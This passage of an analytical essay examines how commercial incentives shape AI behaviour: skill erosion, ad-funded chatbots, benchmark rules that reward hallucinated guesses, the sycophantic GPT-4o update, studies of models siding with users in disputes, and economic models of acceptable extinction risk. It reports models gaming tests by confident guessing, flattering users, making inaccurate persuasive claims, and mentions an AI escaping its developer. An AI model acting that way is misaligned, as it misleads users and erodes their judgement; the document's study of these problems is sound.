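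In the second experiment, people who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so the hints may not have caused the difference. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026) found a similar pattern with logic puzzles, where skill depended less on how often people asked for help than on whether they kept reasoning for themselves.

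Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after about a quarter of an hour, so their results may partly reflect the annoyance of losing a tool. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, reviews several longer studies:

- Bastani and colleagues gave about 1,000 high-school students AI help with mathematics. An ordinary chatbot raised their practice scores by 48% but lowered their later exam scores by 17%. A version that gave hints raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable harm in the exam.
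- Barcaui found that students who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.
- Contractor and Reyes found that AI access raised unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations, and most of the gain lasted at least a week.
- In a trial with 117 people, ChatGPT improved essays but made no detectable difference to what the writers learned.

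Fan concludes that this evidence can't support a claim about the whole population in either direction.

A larger trial, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), has since found a clear benefit among 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed AI tools for their own courses, and the researchers randomly assigned each class to get them immediately or a term later. Scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.32 standard deviations, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.06 to 0.59.

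Course evaluations and measures of student activity did not detectably change. A developer that tracked only satisfaction and engagement would have missed the improvement, so ratings can fail to reflect benefits as well as harms. People also misjudge their own progress. In an experiment in *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), people who had lost their AI help rated their unaided success higher than people who had never had AI help, but did not reliably perform better.

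Evidence from ordinary use is weaker. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) cites data on 26,811 Chinese secondary students, whose homework scores rose and closed-book exam scores fell after they adopted AI. It also cites a study of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found a potentially precancerous growth in 28.4% of these procedures before their hospitals introduced AI and in 22.4% afterward. Other things may have changed over the same period, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes the finding as contested.

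Losing a skill doesn't always reduce autonomy. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who relies on satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars, but still gets where they want to go. The loss matters more if people need the skill to check the AI's work, or if the tool might disappear or become expensive. Sellers also have a reason to welcome dependence, because dependent users find it harder to cancel.

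### What the customer pays for

How a company makes money affects whether it gains from wasting people's time. Suppose a chatbot could finish a task in five minutes or stretch it to fifteen, and each minute costs the company one cent in computing. If advertisers pay three cents a minute for the user's attention, the extra ten minutes add 20 cents to the company's profit.

With a subscription of $20 a month, the same ten minutes cost the company 10 cents, which it recovers only if they raise the chance that the user renews for another month by at least half a percentage point. The company therefore no longer gains from extra minutes themselves, but it still gains from anything that prevents cancellation. Some people renew because the product is useful and others because they can't bear to lose it, and the company earns $20 from each.

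If the company instead charges the user three cents a minute, it again earns 20 cents from stretching the task. Unlike with advertising, the user pays 30 cents more and has a reason to look for a faster product, so per-use pricing works best for customers who check their bills.

The audit by De Freitas and colleagues only partly supports this reasoning. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which showed advertisements, used emotional pressure most often. But Chai also showed advertisements, and it had the lowest rate of the five apps that used such pressure. The audit covered six apps, which is too few to separate the effect of advertising from other differences between the apps.

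Business customers give developers a better incentive to avoid wasting users' time. A law firm that buys AI to review contracts gains nothing when its lawyers spend extra time chatting with the software, and it can switch to a rival supplier if the cost per contract is lower. The supplier's interest and the lawyers' autonomy therefore largely coincide on this point.

Skills are different, because the employer buys the product but employees lose practice by using it. A firm that expects its junior lawyers to leave within two years has little reason to protect skills that their next employer will use. Fan describes an experiment by Shen and Tamkin in which software engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library. Those with AI help scored 17% lower on a later quiz and did not finish significantly faster, so even an employer would have gained little.

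Developers can also make money by helping people do more on their own. In a trial with 968 people, also in Fan's review, participants practised empathic communication with feedback from an AI system and improved by 0.98 standard deviations. A tenant who now understands a lease, or a learner who can hold a conversation in Spanish, has good reason to pay for the tool that helped. This way of making money works best when customers can see their progress, as they can from an exam result.

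Customers can also renew because they trust a product. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm models lost much of their initial charm, while ratings of helpfulness stayed stable. The warm models were also no more helpful than the cold ones. A company that depends on customers staying for years therefore has some reason to invest in usefulness over charm.

### Training for long-term welfare

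Denton and colleagues, who work at Google and its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, argue that current training rewards what people prefer at the time, which can differ from what benefits them later, and that small effects accumulate over repeated use and across a society. They therefore want developers to measure how people fare over weeks, months and years, and to train models on those results as well as on immediate usefulness.

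Social networks first optimised their recommendation models for clicks and later for "long-term value", but they mostly defined that value as users staying on the platform, which addiction can also increase. A longer time horizon doesn't help if a company is still measuring engagement.

The practical obstacles are serious. Long studies are hard to run on a large scale, and a change in someone's life is difficult to trace to a particular chatbot behavior. A company that acted alone might also lose users to a more gratifying rival.

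The main objection in principle is that such training is paternalist. If a nurse who has just finished a night shift asks a chatbot to write a complaint letter and it responds with questions meant to develop her writing skills, it has overridden her decision about how to spend her time. A few companies would also be deciding what is good for millions of people who disagree about how to live. Denton and colleagues recognise the problem, reject any single fixed idea of welfare, and say that developers must state whose welfare they are pursuing, over what period and by which values. Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI system can disempower users by replacing their value judgements with its own, however good the intentions behind it.

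Training on immediate ratings already favours what people want now over what they will want later, so no choice is neutral. But that doesn't entitle a company to decide what people will want later. It would be better to ask them. A developer could contact a sample of users after a month, ask whether they were glad they had sent the message or taken the advice, and train on the answers. It could also let people choose in advance between hints and full answers. A student could then make that choice at the start of term instead of at midnight before a deadline.

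This would answer much of the objection, because the standard would still be the user's own. It would catch harm that people come to regret, but not harm they never notice, such as the false beliefs behind some of the highly rated conversations on Claude.ai. A developer can at least check the evidence for a claim that someone's neighbours are spying on them. It can't check in the same way whether a woman should forgive her brother, so the case for asking her questions and leaving the decision to her is much stronger.

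## Does the market reward AI that tells the truth?

The market rewards accuracy when customers would lose money from a mistake and can find the mistake in time. Many law firms, hospitals, software companies and research laboratories are in that position. Someone who asks a free chatbot about a quarrel with a friend usually isn't. Other customers pay for AI to change people's minds and may not care much if some of its claims are false.

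### Where accuracy sells

Suppose a law firm loses $50,000 each time it files a brief that cites a non-existent case. This happens in one of every 500 briefs prepared with a less accurate AI product, and one of every 5,000 prepared with a more accurate one. The firm loses an average of $100 a brief with the first and $10 with the second, so it should be willing to pay up to $90 more per brief for the second. Doctors and researchers have similar reasons to pay more, since a false answer can harm a patient or waste months of work. Programmers often find errors soonest, because much bad code fails when someone runs it.

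Some tests now reflect what such customers want. *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a results page from the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, also describes the company's legal benchmark, a standard set of 120 tasks from 24 areas of law. Artificial Analysis built the latest version with Harvey, which sells AI to law firms. Work that contains a material hallucination, meaning a significant falsehood the model made up, gets no credit even if it meets every other criterion. Harvey would have little reason to support such a strict rule if its customers didn't care about invented facts, although sales figures would be better evidence.

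As with safety testing, though, customers won't pay extra for accuracy they can't see. A patient, for example, may never find out that a fluent explanation of a scan was wrong.

### Why guessing pays in tests

Customers often compare models by their test scores, so developers have a reason to train for the tests. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that most of these tests reward guessing. Three of the four authors work at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The team asked an openly available model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

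Part of the problem comes from the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate a huge body of text. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns, so a model has little basis for predicting one that appears only once in the text. Kalai and colleagues show that if 20% of the birthdays in the text appear exactly once, the model will probably get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after this stage, even if the text contains no errors.

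Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but this would often lower its test scores. Suppose a correct answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns nothing, and a wrong answer costs k points. If the model has a probability p of being right, its expected score from guessing is

p − (1 − p)k.

Most tests give one point for a right answer and deduct nothing for a wrong one. If a model is 20% confident in an answer, guessing has an expected score of 0.2 points and admitting ignorance scores zero, so the model should guess. If the test deducted one point for a wrong answer, the expected score for guessing would be 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, and the model should decline to answer.

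Guessing can raise a model's benchmark ranking substantially. Suppose two models each know the answers to 700 of 1,000 questions and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The model that answers "I don't know" to the other 300 scores 70%, while the one that guesses gets another 60 right on average and scores 76%, with no penalty for its 240 wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit.

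"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the threshold is t, a correct answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so the model should guess only when its chance of being right is greater than t. The penalty is one point at a threshold of 50% and nine points at 90%. At the 90% threshold, a model that is 85% confident should decline, because its expected score for answering is 0.85 − 0.15 × 9 = −0.5.

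This account suits OpenAI, since it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. Any developer can penalise wrong answers in its own training, but on this account it would then place lower in rankings that customers read. Better tests would not remove the pressure that comes from the people who rate answers during training. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones.

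### How often leading models guess

AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge run by Artificial Analysis, penalises errors. Its net score is in effect the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. When the test appeared, *AA-Omniscience* (2025) reported that all but three models were more likely to hallucinate than to answer correctly. By autumn 2026 the leader, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, had a net score of 67 on a revised version without the questions that had become too easy.

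The company also publishes a "hallucination rate". Of the questions that a model didn't answer correctly, this is the share that it answered wrongly instead of declining or answering in part. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rates, at 4% each on certain settings. Claude Fable 5.2 answered 79% of questions correctly, and its net score of 67 implies that it answered about 12% wrongly. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 12 out of 21, or roughly 57%. The published figures are rounded, so the true rate could be several points higher or lower.

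Claude Fable 5.2 leads because it answers so many questions correctly, even though it often gives a wrong answer when it could have declined. Whether that makes it the better product depends on how much harm an error does to the user. With a nine-point penalty for each wrong answer, the same answers would score 79 − 9 × 12 = −29, which is worse than declining every question. A low hallucination rate doesn't mean that a model can answer many questions correctly. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, came third with a rate of 8%, and a model that declined every question would have a rate of zero.

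The gap between Google's models and Anthropic's suggests that developers have a good deal of control over how often their models guess. It also counts against the strongest reading of Kalai and colleagues' argument, since Google reached a low guessing rate while most benchmarks still gave no credit for caution.

Customers would probably punish guessing more if they could recognise it. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of the models' wrong answers expressed no doubt. Answers that expressed doubt were wrong 64% of the time, but those that didn't were still wrong 40% of the time. The questions were evidently hard, so these rates don't describe everyday use. Some questions left out a detail needed to answer them, just as "Who won the final?" doesn't say which final. The models stated an assumption or mentioned the missing detail first in only 27 of 471 attempts to answer such questions.

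### The update that OpenAI withdrew

Users can also prefer an answer because it flatters them. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, much more sycophantic. OpenAI admitted in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals, which are scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

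Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, which looked good, and a trial with a small number of users, who seemed to like the new version. Some of the company's expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI gave the favourable results more weight than the testers' impressions and released the update.

OpenAI finished releasing the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday the model's sycophancy was clear, and on Monday the company began restoring the old version, which took about a day. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It later promised to block releases over such problems even when user trials look good.

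The episode is evidence on both sides. Within days, OpenAI withdrew a product that its trial users had liked, which suggests that blatant flattery is bad for business. But a model that flattered users more mildly would probably pass the same trial, and it might never cause an outcry. The account of what went wrong also comes from OpenAI itself.

### Advice that takes the user's side

The best evidence on milder flattery comes from Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models 11,587 prompts that asked for advice or described something the user had done or might do. On average, the models endorsed the user's actions 49% more often than people did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. The forum had judged all of these writers to be in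 the wrong, but the models took the writer's side in 51% of cases.

The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American participants. In two of them, people imagined themselves in a dispute like those on the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. People who received sycophantic replies rated themselves as 62% and 43% more in the right in the imagined disputes, and 25% more in the live chat. They were also 28%, 21% and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In messages to the other person, 50% of them apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who received criticism.

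Participants still preferred the sycophantic replies. They rated them 9% to 15% higher for quality, trusted their source more, and said they would be more likely to come back. Some described the flattering models as "objective" or "honest". Telling participants that a reply came from an AI system made them trust it less but didn't protect them from its influence.

The main weakness is that Cheng and colleagues had no neutral comparison. Every participant received either approval or disapproval, because readers often took neutral replies as mild approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves. People who prefer praise to a reprimand might still prefer tactful honesty to both. The experiments also measured what people said they would do after a single exchange. A user who followed bad advice and lost a friend might think less of the chatbot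 a month later.

Still, the person on the other side of the quarrel has no say in the product. If two sisters fall out and each consults a chatbot that takes her side, both may be satisfied customers, but they become surer that they are right, neither apologises, and their disagreement becomes harder to settle.

### What makes AI persuasive?

An assistant that flatters its users mostly confirms what they already think, but a political campaign wants to change people's minds, and AI is good at this. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues, for nine minutes on average. In most conversations, the researchers had told the model to argue for a particular position. They measured people's agreement before and afterwards on a 100-point scale.

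Conversations with an AI model changed people's opinions 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. In one experiment, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained after a month. Larger models tended to be more persuasive, gaining about 1.6 points for each tenfold increase in training computation. But two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart in persuasiveness. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than one point.

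The most effective instruction was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. Telling stories or appealing to people's moral values worked less well. Across the different instructions, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

The models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. The newer version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to use facts and evidence, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining all the most persuasive settings would move opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average setting, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate, compared with 16%.

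However, the false claims don't seem to have made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. After controlling for the total number of claims, they found no sign that inaccurate ones increased persuasion. One form of extra training raised accuracy by about five points without reducing persuasion. The inaccuracy most likely arises because a model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes runs out of accurate ones.

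A campaign therefore gains little from lying outright, but it has no strong reason to pay for checking. Unlike a customer who bears the loss from a false legal citation, a campaign that spreads a false statistic may win votes while voters bear the harm. Hackenburg and colleagues also show that the technique is cheap. They trained a second model to predict which of several draft replies would change opinions most, then used it to choose replies for a small, freely available model. This raised the small model's effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with an older version of GPT-4o. Safeguards at the big companies can't stop someone from doing this on their own computer.

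It is less clear how much of this would happen outside a study, since the participants were paid volunteers and few people choose to spend nine minutes arguing with an AI about transport policy. The researchers also used an AI model to judge most of the 466,769 claims, although its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. They suggested that AI might become more persuasive than even elite human persuaders, and *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) has since reported that it is more persuasive than experts.

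Persuasive AI can also improve public knowledge. Cheng and colleagues cite an experiment by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which conversations with AI durably weakened people's belief in conspiracy theories. To the extent that AI persuades by supplying information, a health service could use it to correct vaccine rumours. Whether persuasive AI spreads truth or error depends largely on who pays for it and whether anyone checks its claims.

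### Adverts beside the answer

By late 2026 advertisers could pay to appear in ChatGPT and in AI Mode, the conversational version of Google's search engine. OpenAI began testing adverts in the United States on 9 February. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), logged-in adults on the free and low-cost Go plans see adverts, while subscribers to the Plus, Pro, Business, Enterprise and Education plans don't. OpenAI says free users can opt out if they accept fewer messages a day.

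Advertising in ChatGPT has grown quickly. By 31 August it was bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* reported totals of 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers, up from 20,000 advertisers in late August, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries*.

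Google has been adding adverts too. *Google AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) reports that the company was extending adverts in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Google promises clear labels. Two weeks later, *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) described a single answer for shoppers with four sponsored placements. *Google prepares to bring ads to the Gemini app* (Adegbola, 2026) reports that the Gemini app is next, and that Google plans to use people's conversations to work out what they might buy.

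The companies are under pressure to go further with advertising. Google's search revenue growth slowed for a second quarter in a row, partly, Google said, because AI Mode earned less from adverts (Southern, 2026, *Google Says Lower AI Mode Monetization Weighed On Search Growth*). OpenAI's advertising revenue had reached a rate of $3 billion a year by 7 December, according to the trade publication Search Engine Land, which carried Adegbola's article.

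OpenAI says that adverts "do not influence the answers" and that it keeps conversations private from advertisers, but its software uses the conversation to choose the adverts. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, explains that a language model interprets what the user wants over several messages, and advertisers then compete for the space in an auction.

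OpenAI sells the adverts and also promises that they don't influence answers, but outsiders could test that promise. They could put the same shopping questions to free and Plus accounts hundreds of times, with the same underlying model, and count how often each recommends an advertiser's product. A difference would be strong evidence of influence, but finding none would be weaker evidence against it, because a model trained to favour advertisers would show the same bias on both types of account. A better test would compare answers about a company's products before and after it starts to advertise, with similar companies that don't advertise as a control.

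OpenAI has a commercial reason to keep its promise, since people who suspect advertisers can influence its answers may leave. Suppose favouring advertisers would bring in an extra $500 million a year and exposure would cost $5 billion in lost business. Favouring them would be profitable on average only if the chance of exposure in a given year were below 10%. Independent tests help by raising that chance.

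An advertiser may not need to influence ChatGPT's own answers. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes Sponsored Agents, which the company began testing in September. A user who clicks on an advert can start a conversation with an AI agent sponsored by a business. Hackenburg and colleagues found that conversation persuades people much better than a written message, at least on political questions. If that also holds for shopping, a sponsored conversation will be worth more to a mattress company than a banner, and the company will have a reason to give its agent plenty of favourable claims. However, false claims about a mattress are easier to punish than false claims about immigration, because the buyer can return the mattress and complain.

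### Correct answers and the people who supply the facts

Even a perfectly accurate assistant, free of flattery and adverts, could leave the public less well informed in the long run. Google's AI Mode combines information from several websites into a full answer, so the user has less need to visit them. This saves the user time, but websites that rely on advertising lose income when fewer people visit.

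Suppose a local newspaper spends $2,000 investigating a hospital's waiting times. If 100,000 people visit the article and each visit earns three cents, the paper takes in $3,000, a profit of $1,000. If visits fall by 44%, it takes in $1,680 and loses $320. The paper may then skip its next investigation, and no AI assistant could answer questions about what that investigation would have found.

The 44% figure is real, but it measures something slightly different. The share of searchers who clicked on Google's top result fell by that much in 2026, according to a study reported in a Search Engine Land headline published alongside Adegbola's. The growth of AI answers is an obvious explanation, but extra adverts or changes to the results page could have contributed. A fall in clicks also doesn't mean an equal loss of journalism. Newspapers funded by subscriptions depend less on search traffic,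 and little is lost if a site that only repeated other people's reporting closes.

AI companies need new facts, which gives them some reason to pay the people who gather them. But if one company pays a newspaper while rival AI companies can summarise the published articles for free, the company that pays has higher costs and no better answers. It would do better with an exclusive agreement, which would protect the newspaper's income but leave people who use other assistants without the information. AI companies therefore have a weaker incentive to keep public knowledge open than to give paying customers correct answers.

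Chatbots may also make public correction of mistakes less common. When a newspaper prints a false figure, thousands of readers see it, and a rival or an expert may object. A chatbot can give the same figure to thousands of people in separate private conversations, where each person sees only their own answer. A lawyer who depends on the figure will probably check it and may complain to the chatbot's supplier, but most other people will repeat it without checking.

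## How much risk of extinction would a company or a country accept?

A company can profit when its AI gives flattering or careless answers because other people bear most of the harm. But extinction would kill the company's owners, staff and customers, and the officials who regulate it, and bankruptcy would protect nobody, so everyone has a strong reason to avoid it. They can still disagree about how much risk is worth taking, mainly because they expect to gain different amounts if AI goes well.

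### The highest acceptable risk

Suppose a person values the future without advanced AI at V0 and a future in which advanced AI works out well at V1. Extinction is worth zero. If p is the chance that AI causes extinction, building it is worthwhile on average when

(1 − p)V1 > V0.

The highest acceptable risk is therefore

p = 1 − V0/V1.

If V0 is 100 and V1 is 125, the cut-off is 20%. A founder who expects AI to bring great power and fame might put V1 at 200, which gives a cut-off of 50%. An office worker who expects slightly cheaper services might put it at 102, which gives a cut-off of about 2%. If the true risk is 10%, the founder wants to go ahead and the office worker doesn't, even though both would lose everything in a disaster.

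*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) finds a related problem in a model of two players racing to build AGI. Both players lose equally in a catastrophe, but only the winner gets the prize. Even a player that fully counts its own loss deploys too early, because that is only half of their combined loss.

The formula also leaves out consent. A patient may reasonably choose surgery with a 20% risk of death, but that doesn't entitle the surgeon to impose the same risk on people who haven't agreed to it.

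### Counting later generations

If the decider also values the lives of later generations at 10,000, V0 rises to 10,100 and V1 to 10,125. The highest acceptable risk then falls from 20% to about 0.25%, because the gain is still 25 but the possible loss is about a hundred times larger.

Adding the same number to both sides assumes that AI does nothing for later generations. If AI instead made the whole future 25% better, V1 would be 12,625 and the cut-off would return to 20%.

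AI might also prevent other disasters. Suppose that engineered pandemics and nuclear war leave later generations with an 80% chance of existing without AI, and a 90% chance if AI works out well. Their expected value is then 8,000 without AI and 9,000 with it. The totals become 8,100 and 9,125, so the cut-off is about 11%.

McAleese argues in *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) that delaying superintelligent AI could raise the risk from other technologies, such as synthetic biology, because such an AI could reduce most of those risks. On this account, delay tends to make humanity safer if the risk from AI is high compared with other risks, and less safe if it is low. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) summarises a similar argument that faster technological progress can lower the total risk by bringing safety sooner.

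These arguments are stronger against never building AI than against delaying it. Suppose a successful AI would make the whole future worth 12,625 units, and that people alive today would lose 10 units from a ten-year wait while later generations would lose nothing. The delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk from AI by only about 0.08 percentage points. If humanity also faced an extra 0.1% chance of extinction from other causes during the wait, the risk from AI would have to fall by about 0.18 points. So a decision-maker who cares about later generations could accept a fairly high risk if the only alternative were never building AI, and still insist on waiting if safety research was making progress.

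### Jones's model of growth and extinction

The values above are invented. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) derives such values from assumptions about growth, death rates and the value of life. Jones, an economist at Stanford, begins with a simple model in which society decides how long to use AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year it is used.

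A year of life for an average American is worth about $250,000, roughly six times annual consumption of $40,000. Another year of AI that raises consumption by 10% at a 1% risk of extinction is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times annual consumption. The ratio eventually reaches ten as people get richer, because they value their lives more and benefit less from each extra dollar.

How long society should use the AI depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, society should use the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total extinction risk of 4%.

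The answer is also very sensitive to the annual risk of extinction. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, another year of AI is worthwhile only while a year of life is worth less than five times annual consumption. A year of life is already worth six times, so at 2% society should never start using AI. Jones says both risk figures are made up.

A second model has a single, immediate risk of extinction and uses the same cut-off formula as above. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. If each doubling of consumption adds half as much wellbeing as the last, an average American's wellbeing is 6 units a year today, and even unlimited consumption would raise it only to 7. Each later year counts about 2% less than the one before. Future wellbeing then totals 325 units without AI and 350 with unlimited consumption starting immediately. The highest acceptable risk is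 therefore 1 − 325/350, or about 7%.

Longer lives change the result much more than extra wealth does, because more consumption can't push a year's wellbeing above 7, while a longer life adds more years. If AI halves the death rate, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200, and the total with unlimited consumption rises from 350 to 467. The cut-off is then about 30%. The table gives the highest acceptable risk in each case Jones considers.

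| Value of each further doubling of consumption | 10% growth | 10% growth, longer lives | Unlimited consumption | Unlimited consumption, longer lives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 27% | 2.6% | 27% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing because, under its assumptions, society would accept almost certain extinction for a small chance of limitless wealth. Many economists prefer assumptions like those in the lower rows.

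The high figures for longer lives need more caution than the others. They are based on the assumption that without AI the death rate would stay at 1% for ever, but ordinary medical research might also lower it, only more slowly. The model also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. As Jones notes, many people think extinction is worse, and they would want lower cut-offs.

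### Discounting

Economists usually discount later benefits to society, much as companies discount later losses. At 2% a year, a benefit in a hundred years counts for about 14% of the same benefit today. Part of this discount is easy to defend, since the people concerned may not be alive to enjoy the benefit, but it is harder to justify counting someone's suffering for less only because they live later.

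In Jones's model, a lower discount rate can raise or lower the highest acceptable risk of extinction. In the middle row of the table, where consumption is unlimited, lowering the rate by about 1.5 percentage points reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1%, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because all later generations, who also live longer, now count for more.

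If a model justifies accepting a 91% chance of extinction, that is a good reason to doubt its assumptions. Because this model hardly discounts the future, it gives enormous weight to a permanent difference in death rates. If people without AI could reach the same life expectancy a century later, the difference would be temporary and the model would no longer justify such a risk.

### How much to spend on lowering the risk

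Society can also pay to make AI safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the value American agencies place on a life when they set safety rules, roughly $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than the approximately $85,000 the United States produces per person in a year.

The main example assumes a 1% risk of extinction over ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, or about $13,000 per American, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. This counts only people alive today. Counting one future generation of the same size raises the best spending level to 29.5% of GDP.

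Nobody knows how much such spending would reduce the risk, so Jones ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from zero to 2%. On average, the best amount to spend was 8.1% of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero, because the risk was tiny or spending hardly reduced it. In the main example, a risk of 0.1% would be too low to justify any spending.

Jones compares these sums with what Americans gave up during the Covid-19 pandemic, which was nearly 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Most of that cost was lost economic activity. The output lost to a slower AI schedule would similarly count as spending on safety, even if no money went to a laboratory.

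Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on preventing catastrophes. They think democratic governments can't base policy on the value of all future generations, because doing so would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive now. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a similar conclusion about spending. They add that if nobody can eliminate the risk of extinction, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop AI that can do all human work. The planner might instead prefer to develop it if extra consumption always adds substantially to wellbeing, as in the top row of Jones's table.

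### Adopting AI slowly

Acemoglu and Lensman (*Regulating Transformative Technologies*, 2024) study a less drastic choice, where society introduces a new technology one industry at a time and watches for signs of danger. The disaster they consider is severe misuse, such as cyberattacks that halt production, and people survive it. Only some industries can return to the old technology afterwards.

In the paper's example, the technology has a 20% chance of being dangerous. If it is, a disaster arrives after 20 years on average, and half of the industries using the technology are unable to switch back. If 20 years pass without a disaster, the chance that the technology is dangerous falls to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%. Society should therefore adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. If the new technology grows by 2.6% a year and the old one by 2%, full adoption should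 take about 40 years.

If the new technology grows by 3.8% a year, adoption should take longer, almost 60 years. A faster-improving technology can do more damage when people misuse it, and it makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. Faster growth is a reason to adopt more slowly if a disaster would cost more than the technology produces, but a reason to adopt sooner if it would cost less.

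Private firms adopt the technology too quickly in this model because they ignore part of the damage to others. They may also adopt it in the wrong industries first. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of AI disinformation, which could be disastrous for democracy but profitable for social media companies. A temporary ban in the most dangerous industries could correct the order, while a tax at the same rate for every industry would only slow adoption.

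The model assumes that people learn about the danger equally fast however widely they use the technology. If they learn mainly by using it, early trials in a few industries make sense. Slow adoption is also less useful against extinction, because no one would be left to switch back. If an AI model escaped from its developer's own computers, low adoption by banks and hospitals wouldn't help.

### Four people deciding

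Jones's model implies that rich people should be especially cautious, although founders seem the most likely to gamble. In the middle row of the table, which assumes unlimited consumption and no change in life expectancy, the cut-off is about 14% for someone who consumes $20,000 a year and 0.7% for someone who consumes $400,000. A billionaire can already buy everything money can buy, and so has almost nothing to gain from becoming richer. Founders who accept a high risk must therefore either want something else, such as power, a place in history or a much longer life, or think that building AI themselves is safer than leaving it to others.

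Diversified shareholders have less to gain from any one company, but they have very little influence over the risk. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), which AI agents wrote from a human outline, examines their position. In its main example, a sudden leap in AI raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share, so that household's consumption falls by 25%. For that household, V1 is lower than V0, so no risk of extinction is worth taking.

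The household still has reason to buy AI shares, because they pay well in the future where its wages fall. Even a 1% chance of such a leap each year roughly doubles the price-to-dividend ratio of AI shares compared with other shares. High share prices lower developers' cost of raising money, so households that would prefer AI to stop may help fund it. As in Pinter's model, each investor takes the shared risk as given, because refusing to buy a few shares would barely change it.

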